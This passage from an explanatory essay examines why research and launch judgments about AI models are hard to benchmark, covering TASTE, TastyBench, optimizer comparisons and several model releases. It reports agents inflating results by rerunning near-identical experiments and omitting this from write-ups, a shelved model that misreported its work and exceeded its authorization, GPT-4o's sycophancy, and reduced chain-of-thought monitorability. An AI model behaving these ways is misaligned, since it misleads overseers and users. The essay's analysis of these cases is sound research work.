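| How the agent picks the next experiment | Average normalized score | Share of the oracle's gain over random choice |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 | 0% |
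| A language model reads the candidates | 0.711 | 42% |
| A language model also runs pilot experiments | 0.729 | 70% |
| The oracle runs every candidate | 0.748 | 100% |

The gap between each row and the oracle is close to the regret defined by the formula, with $A$ limited to 15 candidates. Both language-model versions reached the random version's 24-hour score in about 15 hours, which would be a compute multiplier of about 1.6 relative to random choice.

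The method requires a lot of computing. An ordinary evaluation already uses 200 GPUs for 24 hours, and the oracle would need about 15 times that much if the rejected candidates ran for as long as the chosen ones. This is possible in an experiment on a 24-hour task, though Foster and colleagues call that much computing prohibitive for real use. Nobody is going to run the 14 alternatives when a single training run occupies a large data center for months.

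Another problem with the oracle is that it picks the candidate with the best current score, even though a change that does badly at first may lead to something better two steps later. Foster and colleagues addressed this in a test that needed fewer resources, which they used during development. They took 1,000 pairs of rival candidates from earlier runs and defined the better one as the candidate that, itself or through a descendant, reached the higher test score. They acknowledge that this definition is biased. The agent had preferred to build on candidates with good early scores, so those candidates had more chances to produce a good descendant. If the agent abandoned a candidate with a poor early score, that candidate counts as the worse choice even if it would eventually have led to the higher score.

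They also discarded pairs with nearly equal scores, since noise could have decided which was higher. Garikaparthi and colleagues dropped papers with small improvements for much the same reason, and both filters again exclude close decisions.

### Asking experts which proposal is better

In AI safety research, often no experiment could settle which project was the better choice, because much of the work concerns risks from future systems. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) therefore uses the preferences of experienced researchers as the standard. In this benchmark, which is separate from TasteVal, a model has to predict which of two research proposals a researcher preferred.

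They started with 93 proposals that people had written for a four-month research fellowship at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have motivated these proposals, then wrote new proposals to answer those questions. Selection left 45 questions with three proposals each. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience rated the proposals, with four of them reading each set. They scored each proposal from 1 (a typical idea from a language model) to 5 (an idea worthy of an experienced full-time researcher) and rated their own confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

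To check the revised scores, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of two outside researchers, the other pair, who had not taken part in that discussion. Before the discussions, the researchers had agreed 53% of the time, barely above chance. The table shows agreement after the discussions, leaving out ties. When two proposals answered different questions, often no outside researcher had scored both, so Baig and colleagues took each proposal's score from the outside researchers who had rated it.

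| Preferences kept | Comparisons, same question | Agreement | Comparisons, different questions | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 285 | 49% | 8,511 | 51% |
| Strong confidence | 58 | 68% | 830 | 64% |
| Strong confidence and a gap of at least two points | 18 | 83% | 135 | 79% |

Discussion alone didn't make the researchers agree more with outsiders. Agreement rose clearly above chance only for preferences a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion, and it rose further when the two scores were far apart. The final benchmark uses both filters and limits each proposal to ten appearances, which leaves 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that outside researchers agree with 77% of its labels.

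About 6% of the same-question comparisons pass both filters, and under 2% of the others do. Baig and colleagues explain that they deliberately looked for cases where people agree, because otherwise the right answer is unclear. That is a reasonable way to build a benchmark, but 72% of the researchers' scores were a 2 or a 3, so a typical choice was between proposals at most one point apart, and the benchmark contains no such choices. Someone who runs a research group needs little help rejecting a 1 in favor of a 4, but finds it difficult to decide which of two 3s to fund.

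In the recorded discussions of these disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal in 17% of cases, one didn't know about relevant earlier work in 9%, and both found the text confusing in 6%. Conversation can clear up these problems. But in 23% of cases the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalize, and someone would have to do the research to settle the question. In another 21% they disagreed about how to weigh importance, novelty and tractability, which no research result would settle. Both of these kinds of disagreement are typical of judgment-heavy work, and a filter for agreement will tend to remove them.

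It doesn't remove all of them. On 16 of the 92 pairs, most of the outside judgments disagreed with the label, and on six they were evenly split. Claude Fable 5, the best model, matched the label on 64% of the pairs where most outside judgments agreed with the label and on 56% of those where most disagreed. The second group has only 16 pairs, so that difference means little.

Overall, Fable 5 was right 60% of the time, against the estimated 77% for people, and most other models did no better than chance. This is the clearest sign in any of these benchmarks that models are worse than people at choosing research, but the comparison has several weaknesses:

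- The margin of error for each model is about 10 percentage points in either direction.
- Four proposals appear in ten pairs each. Without those pairs, agreement among people falls to about 70% and Fable 5 scores 62%, so the gap shrinks from 17 points to 8.
- Fable 5 scored 69% when the proposals answered different questions, but 31% when they answered the same one. Models tended to favor the proposal that answered the question more directly, although the instructions told them not to. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on those 18 pairs by an average of 17 points.
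- The human labels come from researchers who had talked to a colleague and felt sure of their answer, whereas each model answered alone and had to answer every time.

The researchers also had only 90 minutes to read 15 proposals and 60 minutes to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. A person choosing how to spend four months would normally take longer.

Nobody carried out the proposals, so the labels record which ones researchers liked, not which would have worked. One researcher's preferences supply 38 of the 92 labels. A model with better judgment than the ten researchers would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them, so a score on TASTE can't show that a model is better than its judges. Baig and colleagues argue that the measure is still useful, because a model that predicts experts' judgments could replace some of their feedback in everyday work. That seems right for the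 clear cases the benchmark contains.

### Waiting for the field's verdict

A third approach is to look at old research and see what became of it. This needs no experts, and the delay is no longer a problem because it is already over. For *TastyBench*, Parv Mahajan and two co-authors used citations as the measure of value in December 2025. They collected 200 papers on reinforcement learning for language models from the first three months of 2024, each with at least 20 citations. They kept the 38 that proposed better algorithms for mathematics, coding and reasoning, and fitted a line to each paper's citations over its first 15 months:

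$$C(t) = a + bt$$

Here $C(t)$ is the number of citations after $t$ months. The slope $b$, called citation velocity, determines a paper's place in the true ranking. A language model summarized the idea of each paper without its results. The model under test then compared the ideas in pairs and recommended one from each. Its recommendations produced a second ranking, and its score was the correlation between the two rankings.

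Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, all since overtaken by newer models, did about equally badly. Telling them that only citation velocity mattered didn't help. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a correlation of 0.525 when it could read each paper's full introduction and methods, which often hint at the results. Mahajan and his co-authors concluded that these models didn't have superhuman taste. They didn't claim that the models were worse than people, since no person had tried the task.

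Low scores on such a test are hard to interpret because citations are a weak measure of value. *TastyBench* points out that citation counts may reflect the fame of a paper's authors or the computing power behind it. The sample also contains only work that succeeded well enough to be published and cited, so it includes almost none of the failing ideas that a researcher deciding what to try next mostly needs to avoid.

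Citations also can't measure the value of the options not taken. Once a field adopts a method, later papers cite the one that introduced it, even if a neglected alternative would have worked better. The alternative gets no citations because nobody pursued it. Even in hindsight, then, we can fill in the regret formula's values only for the options that people chose and published.

A reader of *TastyBench* suggested instead giving a model a summary of a field at some past date, asking it to propose research topics, and grading how closely these matched the work that followed. The authors replied that this assumes "real-life trends provide the best ground truth", a weakness they saw to a lesser degree in their own method. Jaffe and Sherburn cite a benchmark of roughly this kind, Bo Jiang's *HindSight* (2026), which matches generated ideas to later papers with high impact. An excellent proposal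 that nobody pursued would match nothing. Other researchers have used conference acceptance as the measure, which is available sooner than citations but depends on reviewers, whose unreliability makes people prefer automatic grading.

Grading by hindsight also has a timing problem. If a model finished training after a paper became famous, it may recall the paper's success instead of predicting it. Benchmark builders can avoid this by using papers that appeared after the model's training ended, but then they have to wait for the citations. With a 15-month window like the one in *TastyBench*, they would have to wait until well over a year after training ended to score the model.

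### Designing a study and picking a question

None of this shows whether models that design good experiments also pick good problems. Hall and Myers tested both skills in political science. They had 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic propose studies of cause and effect in American politics, with 15 attempts per model. Doctoral students and language models then compared the proposals with condensed versions of highly cited papers by Jim Snyder, a leading scholar in the field, without knowing which was which. For each pair, they judged which design would answer its question more convincingly and which study would teach them more about something important.

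When graders compared proposals on design, they preferred GPT-4's to Snyder's only 9% of the time, but almost all models released in 2026 beat him. Even the newest models mostly lost to him on the importance of the question. This fits the distinction between tactical and strategic taste, and it is a reason to be cautious about treating a high TasteVal score as evidence of good problem selection.

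The comparison isn't quite even, though. Some of Snyder's papers are decades old, so his designs may look dated beside proposals that draw on newer methods. But his questions have an advantage, because Hall and Myers used papers that had already proved influential, while the models' proposals were whatever they produced in 15 attempts.

The human graders also showed no consistent agreement about which questions were better. Hall and Myers suggest that the quality of a question may not be well defined in a field like theirs, and that people may value a question partly because a person asked it. If so, a model has no definite standard to meet. But the researchers who rated proposals for TASTE also agreed no more often than chance at first. Discussion and filtering then uncovered a small set of judgments that most of them shared. Low agreement on a first reading may therefore mean that people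 disagree about what matters, or only that they haven't thought about it long enough.

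## Why is it hard to score a judgment that a result is real?

Suppose the researcher in the data-mix example removes duplicated pages from the new data, and the model's score on the reasoning test rises from 62.0 to 62.6. A script can compute both scores, but someone still has to decide whether removing duplicates improved the model. An apparent improvement can be false for at least five reasons, and each needs a different check.

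| Cause | How it produces a false gain | Check | Cost of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed noise | The new run was lucky | Repeat both versions with several seeds | Several times the original experiment |
| Untuned baseline | Someone adjusted the settings of the new version but not the old one | Tune both with equal effort | Often dozens of runs |
| Bug | The code does something other than what the researcher believes | Read the code, or write it again independently | Skilled labor |
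| Leaked test data | Test questions or answers got into the training data | Search the training data, or write a new test | Low for a search, high for a new test |
| Dependence on scale | The gain exists in a small model but shrinks in a larger one | Train larger models | Up to the cost of the run that the experiment was meant to inform |

### How large a gap can luck produce?

Seed noise is the easiest of these to calculate. Suppose the test score has a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.4$ across seeds, and treat each score as an independent draw from a normal distribution. The gap between two single runs then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, or about 0.57. If the change does nothing, the probability of a gap of at least 0.6 in its favor is

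$$P(\text{gap} \geq 0.6) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{0.6}{\sqrt{2} \cdot 0.4}\right) = 1 - \Phi(1.06) \approx 0.14$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. A team that tries 20 useless changes should therefore expect about three false wins. If it compares all 20 with the same baseline run, the average is still three, but the false wins bunch together. An unlucky baseline run of 61.6 would produce about six of them, and a lucky one of 62.4 would produce almost none.

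The probability that the researcher's change is useless differs from the 14% because it also depends on how often such changes work. Suppose 10 out of 100 changes truly add 0.6 points and the other 90 do nothing. About five of the good changes will show a gap of at least 0.6, along with about 13 of the useless ones, so roughly 70% of the changes that appear to work will be useless. A researcher whose ideas work more often can trust the same gap more, but no script can calculate that rate from the two scores.

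More runs reduce the noise. The usual formula for the number of runs per arm (the baseline is one arm and the change is the other) is

$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2\,(z_{0.975} + z_{0.80})^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{2 \cdot 0.4^2 \cdot (1.96 + 0.84)^2}{0.6^2} \approx 7$$

Here $\delta$ is the true gain the researcher wants to detect, and $z_p$ is the value a standard normal variable stays below with probability $p$. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, so a change with no effect will appear to have one, good or bad, 5% of the time. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.6. The normal approximation treats $\sigma$ as known. A researcher who has to estimate it from the same runs needs about eight runs per arm, and more if an occasional run goes badly wrong.

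### What the formula leaves to judgment

The researcher has to choose $\delta$, the size of gain the test should detect, and the number of runs needed grows with $1/\delta^2$. Detecting a gain of 0.3 points takes 28 runs per arm, or 56 in total. Whether that is worth doing depends on what the team would do with the answer. On one machine, the test takes less than five hours if each run takes five minutes, but more than a year if each run takes a week.

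A team can save runs by retesting only the promising changes. Running the baseline and each of 20 changes seven times takes 147 runs. Running everything once and then giving the winners seven fresh runs each takes about 49 if all the changes are useless. But a change that truly adds 0.6 points would fail the first round half the time, so this plan misses many good ideas. The better plan depends on how many good ideas the team has and how much it matters to miss one.

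The researcher also has to decide when to stop running experiments. Looking at the results after every few runs and stopping as soon as the gap becomes significant makes a false alarm more likely. With ten evenly spaced looks, the probability rises from 5% to about 19%. Statisticians have stricter rules for repeated looks, but the researcher still has to judge whether the risk of a mistake justifies more runs. A small change may need little checking if the team can easily undo it, but much more if it is going into a training run that will occupy a data center for months.

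More seeds also don't help with the other four causes. If the test questions leaked into the training data, the gain will probably appear with every seed. Seven runs per arm would then give the team strong statistical evidence that reasoning had improved when it hadn't.

### How claims about faster optimizers changed under scrutiny

An optimizer is the rule that a training program uses to adjust a model's parameters, the numbers inside the model, in response to its errors. AdamW has long been the standard optimizer for language models. Many papers have proposed replacements and claimed that these replacements train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast, yet few developers of large models had switched by 2025. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested ten alternatives to find out how much of the claimed speed-up was real.

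They measured speed by the amount of training text an optimizer needs to reach a given loss, the model's average error on held-out text. For each model size $N$, they fitted a curve to AdamW's loss after training on $D$ tokens:

$$\hat{L}_N(D) = \alpha_N D^{-B_N} + \beta_N$$

If a new optimizer reaches some loss after $D_{new}$ tokens, the curve gives the number of tokens $D_{AdamW}$ that AdamW would need to reach the same loss. The speed-up is $D_{AdamW}/D_{new}$.

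The first problem was the baseline, AdamW. Several earlier papers had taken its learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the parameters, from the published recipe for GPT-3. Wen and colleagues found that changing this one setting made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. A new optimizer could therefore appear to double training speed without being any better than a well-tuned AdamW.

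A setting that suits one optimizer may handicap another, so giving both the same settings doesn't make the comparison fair. For example, weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero, worked best at about 0.1 for AdamW and about 0.6 for another optimizer, Lion. So Wen and colleagues tuned each optimizer separately. They varied one setting at a time, kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change helped. This is hill-climbing, which an agent could do with a script. It was harder to realize that the baseline needed to be tuned just as carefully, and many researchers had missed this.

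The table gives results for four of the optimizers. For Muon, Soap and Mars, the third column gives figures for the family of similar optimizers each belongs to.

| Optimizer | Claimed speed-up | Speed-up over tuned AdamW, models up to 520 million parameters | Same, 1.2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 2 | About 1.3 | About 1.1 |
| Soap | 1.4 | About 1.3 | About 1.1 |
| Mars | 2 | Under 1.2 | Not tested |
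| Sophia | 2 | No significant speed-up | Not tested |

No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as tuned AdamW. Soap's originally claimed speed-up was the closest to the measured value, and its developers were among the few who had tuned their baseline independently. The speed-ups shrank as the models grew. At 1.2 billion parameters, the model trained with Muon averaged 66.98 on ten standard tests and the one trained with AdamW averaged 67.15, so the remaining speed-up didn't visibly improve the scores. A curve fitted to 16 runs predicts that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at seven billion parameters with the smallest amount of data considered.

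The researchers didn't train a model that large, so this prediction is less certain than their measurements. The developers of Kimi K2, a far larger model, did choose a variant of Muon. They may have had evidence from experiments at their own scale, or they may have valued something other than the loss after training on a fixed amount of text.

Sophia's developers largely followed the right procedure, including tuning the learning rate of the baseline, AdamW. But the program that fed text to the model did not fully shuffle it. According to Wen and colleagues, this made the best learning rate for AdamW much lower than with properly shuffled text. A reviewer who checked only whether the baseline had been tuned would have approved the comparison.

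Researchers can also misjudge a result by stopping training runs early. Training programs usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, and during this phase the loss curves of two optimizers can cross, sometimes more than once. An optimizer that leads halfway through may therefore finish behind, which makes it hard to save money by comparing unfinished runs.

Even this much work didn't settle the ranking. Another group ran a similar comparison at about the same time and found that Mars beat Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update. The other group's most thoroughly tuned experiments used batches of at most 0.1 million tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 0.4 million. If that explanation is right, both results could be real under their own conditions, and a benchmark couldn't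 store a single correct answer to "Is Muon faster than Mars?"

### Why a benchmark can't easily supply the right answer

To grade a judgment that a result is real, the benchmark's builder needs to know whether the result is real. For the optimizers, finding out took a research project with hundreds of tuning decisions. Checks across model sizes are expensive even when the procedure is fixed. OpenRSI, an early-stage project that builds large research tasks for agents, lists 18,432 H100 hours for one run of a task with models from 550 million to about 2.5 billion parameters. That run would cost about $46,000 at the $2.50 per GPU hour that Jaffe and Sherburn use in their cost estimates, and frontier models are much larger.

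Whether a result counts as real can also depend on the standard of proof. Prime Intellect, an AI company, gave agents a public challenge to train a model in as few steps as possible. The leaderboard had accepted the baseline at 3,250 steps, but the same entry needed 3,290 to pass Prime Intellect's own verification. A new method that passed at 3,270 would be better than the second figure but worse than the first. The builder has to choose a standard before a script can grade results, and a stricter standard needs more runs.

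A script can grade this judgment if the benchmark's builder plants a known error. For example, the builder could copy some test questions into the training data, show an agent the inflated score and ask whether the improvement is real. But a suspicious result and a request to assess it strongly hint that something is wrong. In ordinary research nobody gives that hint, and much of the skill is deciding which promising results need a second look.

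The benchmark therefore has to include sound results too, or an agent could get full marks by rejecting everything. This partly brings back the original problem, because the builder must establish that those results are sound. The Sophia comparison would have looked like a good candidate for a sound result before anyone examined how the program shuffled its text.

The proportion of planted errors in a benchmark also affects how often an agent's flags are correct. Suppose an agent flags 80% of false results and 20% of sound ones. If half the results in the benchmark are false, 80% of the agent's flags are correct. If only one result in 20 is false in the team's daily work, about 17% of the flags are correct, and the researchers might soon start to ignore them. A benchmark should report the flag rates for false and sound results separately, since a single accuracy figure doesn't show this difference.

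Planted errors also tend to be small and self-contained, such as a leaked file or a wrong line of code. To plant an effect that vanishes at larger scale, a builder must already know of one, and the agent needs enough computing power to train larger models to check for it. Giving the agent the results from the larger models would make the check feasible, but it would also reveal which check to do.

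Builders could instead use mistakes that researchers made by accident and others later discovered, such as the shuffling problem. These are more realistic, and someone has already done the work of finding the answer. But the correction is public, so a newer model may have been trained on it. The agent would then get the right answer without judging the evidence.

### What AI agents do with noisy results

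TasteVal gives some evidence about how models handle noise when they aren't told to look for it. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human experts measured the spread between runs in their first experiment and later discarded any single-run improvement smaller than that spread. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed.

Fable 5.1 still scored well despite this omission. Its compute multiplier was 1.68 on the seven tasks it agreed to do, although the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.76 to 3.81. One explanation is that TasteVal rewards the final solution and not the beliefs behind it. Adopting a useless but harmless change leaves the score about the same, while repeating the experiment would use part of the 40 GPU hours. Skipping the check may therefore be a sensible strategy for the benchmark, but it would be a worse one for a team that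 has to explain which of its changes worked, or that plans to carry all of them over to a much larger model.

TasteVal's low-noise scoring also makes repeated runs less important than elsewhere. Jaffe and Sherburn measured the remaining noise in four of the tasks by running 24 experiments nine times each, for a total of 216 runs. Their published example task trains every submission with one fixed seed. This makes a score repeatable, but luck still affects it, because a trivial change such as reordering the documents can change the score.

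Epoch AI gave agents a larger budget and a harder goal in InnovationEval, which tests whether an agent can independently match an innovation from a recent paper. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarizes early results. The innovation to match was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had not seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each received 3,000 GPU hours to invent a method for post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on general text, and had to beat a strong existing baseline.

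Neither Sol's method nor Fable 5's came close to SDPO. On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when scores were compared at similar training times and only the part of the method that the task allowed was counted. Fable 5's method produced no improvement, contrary to its write-up.

Both agents had inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs, which made a high score by chance more likely. In the noise example, if someone runs the unchanged baseline 20 times and reports only the best score, that score will average about 62.75, higher than the 62.6 that looked like an improvement. Held-out data may not expose this, because the luckiest model may really be slightly better than the others on new questions, even though all 20 were trained the same way.

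The transcripts show that both agents recognized what they were doing. Fable 5 described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model). In its write-up, it mentioned these runs only in passing and only for some metrics, while Sol didn't mention its own at all. So the agents apparently understood seed noise well enough to exploit it, and the failure was in their reporting. Owen and Bye are unsure how much of this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behavior. Regardless, people had to check every result, which reduced the benefit of having agents do the research.

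Agents can also make the opposite mistake. Owen and Bye tested newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several negative experiments, although the method had worked in the paper. Its implementation may have had a bug, or it may have given up too soon. A researcher who got similar results with a new idea would have to decide whether the idea or the test was at fault, with no published result to consult.

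These findings come from a single innovation and a few models, and Epoch AI has since tested newer models. *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 report on how Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra handle Epoch AI's own work tasks, in which no model met its standard for employees. The report addresses a broader question than whether the models can recognize a false result.

OpenAI's internal figures cover far more work but are harder to interpret. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 35% of those that involved launching them. TechRadar's coverage of the report, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, gives 58% for analytical tasks and adds that work which appears complete can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. If nobody notices a mistake, the task is counted as a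 success, so these estimates may be too high for tasks where errors are hard to see.

One project is more encouraging. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, gave an agent 11,000 H100 hours to find the best data mix for a model that processes images and text. The agent ran experiments to challenge conclusions the company's researchers had drawn earlier, and it found flaws in the benchmarks. Nobody had planted these flaws. The agent's best mix also raised the average score from 58.8% to 62.8%. A poorly tuned baseline probably doesn't explain the gain, because the researchers had used more than 200,000 H100 hours on comparisons and experiments to improve the old mix. But the model and the evaluation stayed fixed, so the result doesn't show whether the new mix would also be better for a larger model or on different tests.

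## Why is a decision to launch a model hard to score?

Suppose the team in the data-mix example has finished its checks and trusts every number. It still has to decide whether to release the model, and for that it needs several kinds of evidence. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists what the company collected before it updated the model behind ChatGPT:

- **Offline evaluations:** fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness.
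- **Safety evaluations:** tests that the model had to pass, mostly about harm that a malicious user could do with it.
- **Hands-on testing:** experienced employees spent time talking to the model, a stage the company informally calls "vibe checks".
- **A/B tests:** a small number of users received the new model, and the company looked at their ratings, their preferences between replies and their usage.

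OpenAI also tests whether its most capable models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Cost matters too, since a slightly weaker model may be the better product if it is much cheaper to run.

### Dominance and weighting

The decision is easy when one candidate dominates another, which means that it is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. If $m_i(X)$ is the score of candidate $X$ on metric $i$, with higher scores better, then $A$ dominates $B$ if

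$$m_i(A) \geq m_i(B) \text{ for every } i \quad \text{and} \quad m_i(A) > m_i(B) \text{ for at least one } i$$

A script can check whether one candidate dominates another, meaning that it is ahead on every metric, and nobody has to decide how much each metric matters. But dominance gets rarer as metrics are added. If two candidates each had an even chance of being ahead on any metric, independently of the others, one would dominate the other 25% of the time with three metrics and 0.2% of the time with ten. Real metrics tend to rise together, which makes dominance more common than that, but a launch can involve so many tests that it may still be rare.

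A new model can improve on one safety metric and get worse on another. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, it received roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behavior as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model was harder to monitor through its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Someone had to decide whether the better behavior made up for the weaker monitoring.

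The usual way to compare candidates when neither dominates is weighting. Each metric gets a weight $w_i$, the weights sum to 1, and the total score is

$$S(X) = \sum_i w_i \, m_i(X)$$

Suppose the team has two candidates. A uses the new data mix, which made the model better at code and worse at reasoning, and B uses a compromise between the old mix and the new one.

| Candidate | Coding | Reasoning | Safety test | Total, weights 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | Total, weights 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 |
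|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 | 70 | 72.5 | 67.5 |
| B | 72 | 70 | 69 | 70.75 | 70.25 |

Candidate A wins if coding gets half the weight, and candidate B wins if reasoning does. The right weights can't be inferred from the scores. If someone picked the weights at random, with every combination equally likely, each candidate would win about half the time.

Equal weights favor B by 70.33 to 70, but this result depends on the scale. On AIRS-Bench's logarithmic scale, where equal percentage cuts in errors count equally, equal weights favor A, because A makes 29% fewer coding errors than B, while B makes only 25% fewer reasoning errors than A. Choosing a scale therefore partly sets the weights, and this choice is easier to overlook than the choice of weights itself.

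If a benchmark specifies how much weight each score gets in the launch decision, the agent only has to do the arithmetic, and the benchmark doesn't test the judgment it was designed to test. A company could write down its weights before seeing any scores, which would stop people from adjusting them to favor the model they prefer. But choosing the weights would still be most of the work, and no script could grade that choice.

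### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a modest change in the model's behavior affected many conversations.

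The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI later said it believed the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. People sometimes prefer agreeable replies, so the ratings probably made the problem worse.

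Before launch, the offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. The only bad sign came from hands-on testing, where some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for a while.

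The company therefore had to weigh good results from automated evaluations and A/B tests against its testers' vague unease. It launched the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was trusting those results over the testers.

That criticism is easier to make in hindsight. The testers were right this time, but one case can't show how often such unease is a false alarm. If they had felt the same about several earlier updates that turned out fine, launching might have been a reasonable decision that went badly. To grade the decision fairly, a benchmark's builder would need to know how reliable the testers usually were. Companies update their main models too rarely to build up a long record of this. OpenAI, for example, had made five major updates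 to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year.

The deciding evidence came after the launch. OpenAI spent two days watching early usage and feedback, and by Sunday, April 27, it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night the company reduced the harm by changing the system prompt, the instructions given to the model before each conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A larger A/B test might not have helped, because OpenAI says these tests lacked the right signals to show sycophancy. If people like being flattered, collecting more of their ratings would only confirm that preference.

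OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy and promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is a rough measurement or a tester's impression. It also planned an early trial for users who want to give feedback. The sycophancy tests let a script check for part of what went wrong, but OpenAI also promised to give more weight to testers' impressions, which no script can produce.

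### The release OpenAI shelved in September 2026

OpenAI made the opposite choice with GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to release the model in October 2026 but announced in late September that it would not. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests. In some tests, GPT-6.1 Astra didn't accurately report what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorized work without asking first.

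The model was better than its predecessor in other ways. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports an improvement in "model laziness", the tendency to slack off when a task gets difficult. So neither model was better in every way. The two results may be related, since a model that persists through obstacles may also be more likely to bypass restrictions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the decision as a trade-off and said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorization and on telling users about its work.

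This time the tests came before the launch and measured the behavior that worried people, so the decision looks better founded than the one about GPT-4o. But nobody can check it against the outcome, because nobody sees what would have happened after a cancelled launch, just as nobody learns the value of a research project that was passed over. GPT-6.1 Astra might have caused serious harm, or users might have found it a bit pushy and very useful.

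Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later, on November 17. Its release doesn't show what GPT-6.1 Astra would have done. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, OpenAI had planned to train the shelved model's base further for later versions, so even a successor built on it would behave differently.

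Companies can use simulation to estimate part of what would have happened if they had launched a model they shelved. They could run the model on the 54,000 coding tasks that OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra and have people count how often it exceeded its authorization. This would help with known problems in familiar work, but it would help less with problems like GPT-4o's sycophancy, which OpenAI had no test for and which became clear only when the public used the model.

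### What would count as the right answer?

TasteVal and TASTE test research choices but not launch decisions. A benchmark for launch decisions could give an agent everything a company knew the day before a launch, including the testers' remarks, and have it decide whether to go ahead. The benchmark's builder would need a correct answer for each case.

One option is to treat the company's own decision as the correct answer. In the GPT-4o case, that answer would be "launch", and an agent would lose marks for heeding the warning that OpenAI later wished it had heeded. Grading by the outcome instead would make the correct answer "don't launch". But this method can't grade decisions about GPT-6.1 Astra or any other cancelled launch. It only works for models that somebody considered good enough to release, which excludes many cases where caution might have been a mistake.

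The builder could also keep only cases where every reasonable weighting leads to the same decision. This resembles TASTE's filter for agreement and has the same drawback. It would keep a case where the candidate dominates the current model but exclude the choice between A and B.

A yes-or-no answer also leaves out most of a company's options, such as launching to some customers first, switching off a risky feature, adding monitoring or waiting a month. An agent that recommended one of these might be right, but the historical record would rarely show how well its plan would have worked.

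### Setting thresholds in advance

Companies can partly address this problem by turning some of the decision into rules before they see the results. A rule might set a minimum score on a safety test or require certain safeguards for any model whose capabilities reach a certain level. A script can check a minimum score, and people who badly want to launch will find it harder to justify ignoring a limit they set months earlier.

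Suppose the team choosing between candidates A and B requires at least 65 on the safety test. Both pass, so the choice still depends on the weights. If the minimum is 70, B fails by one point and A wins, even if the team cares mostly about reasoning. But a one-point difference may be noise, and someone had to choose a minimum of 70 instead of 69.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a set of rules of the second kind. It sorts models into levels such as High and Critical in areas including cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, and OpenAI ties its safeguards to these levels. GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. Before releasing it, OpenAI limited the most advanced cybersecurity features to a group of testers and added monitoring that can stop unauthorized activity. The threshold helped determine how OpenAI released the model,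 which still went on sale.

A more recent example is GPT-6.2 Astra, which reached the Critical level in cybersecurity and the High level in biology and chemistry. It was also the first model OpenAI released to the public at the High level in self-improvement. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó dos modelos nuevos para ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the cybersecurity rating brought stricter safeguards, which OpenAI says also restrict some legitimate security research. The rule required strong safeguards, but people still had to judge whether these were strong enough and whether the protection justified restricting legitimate research.

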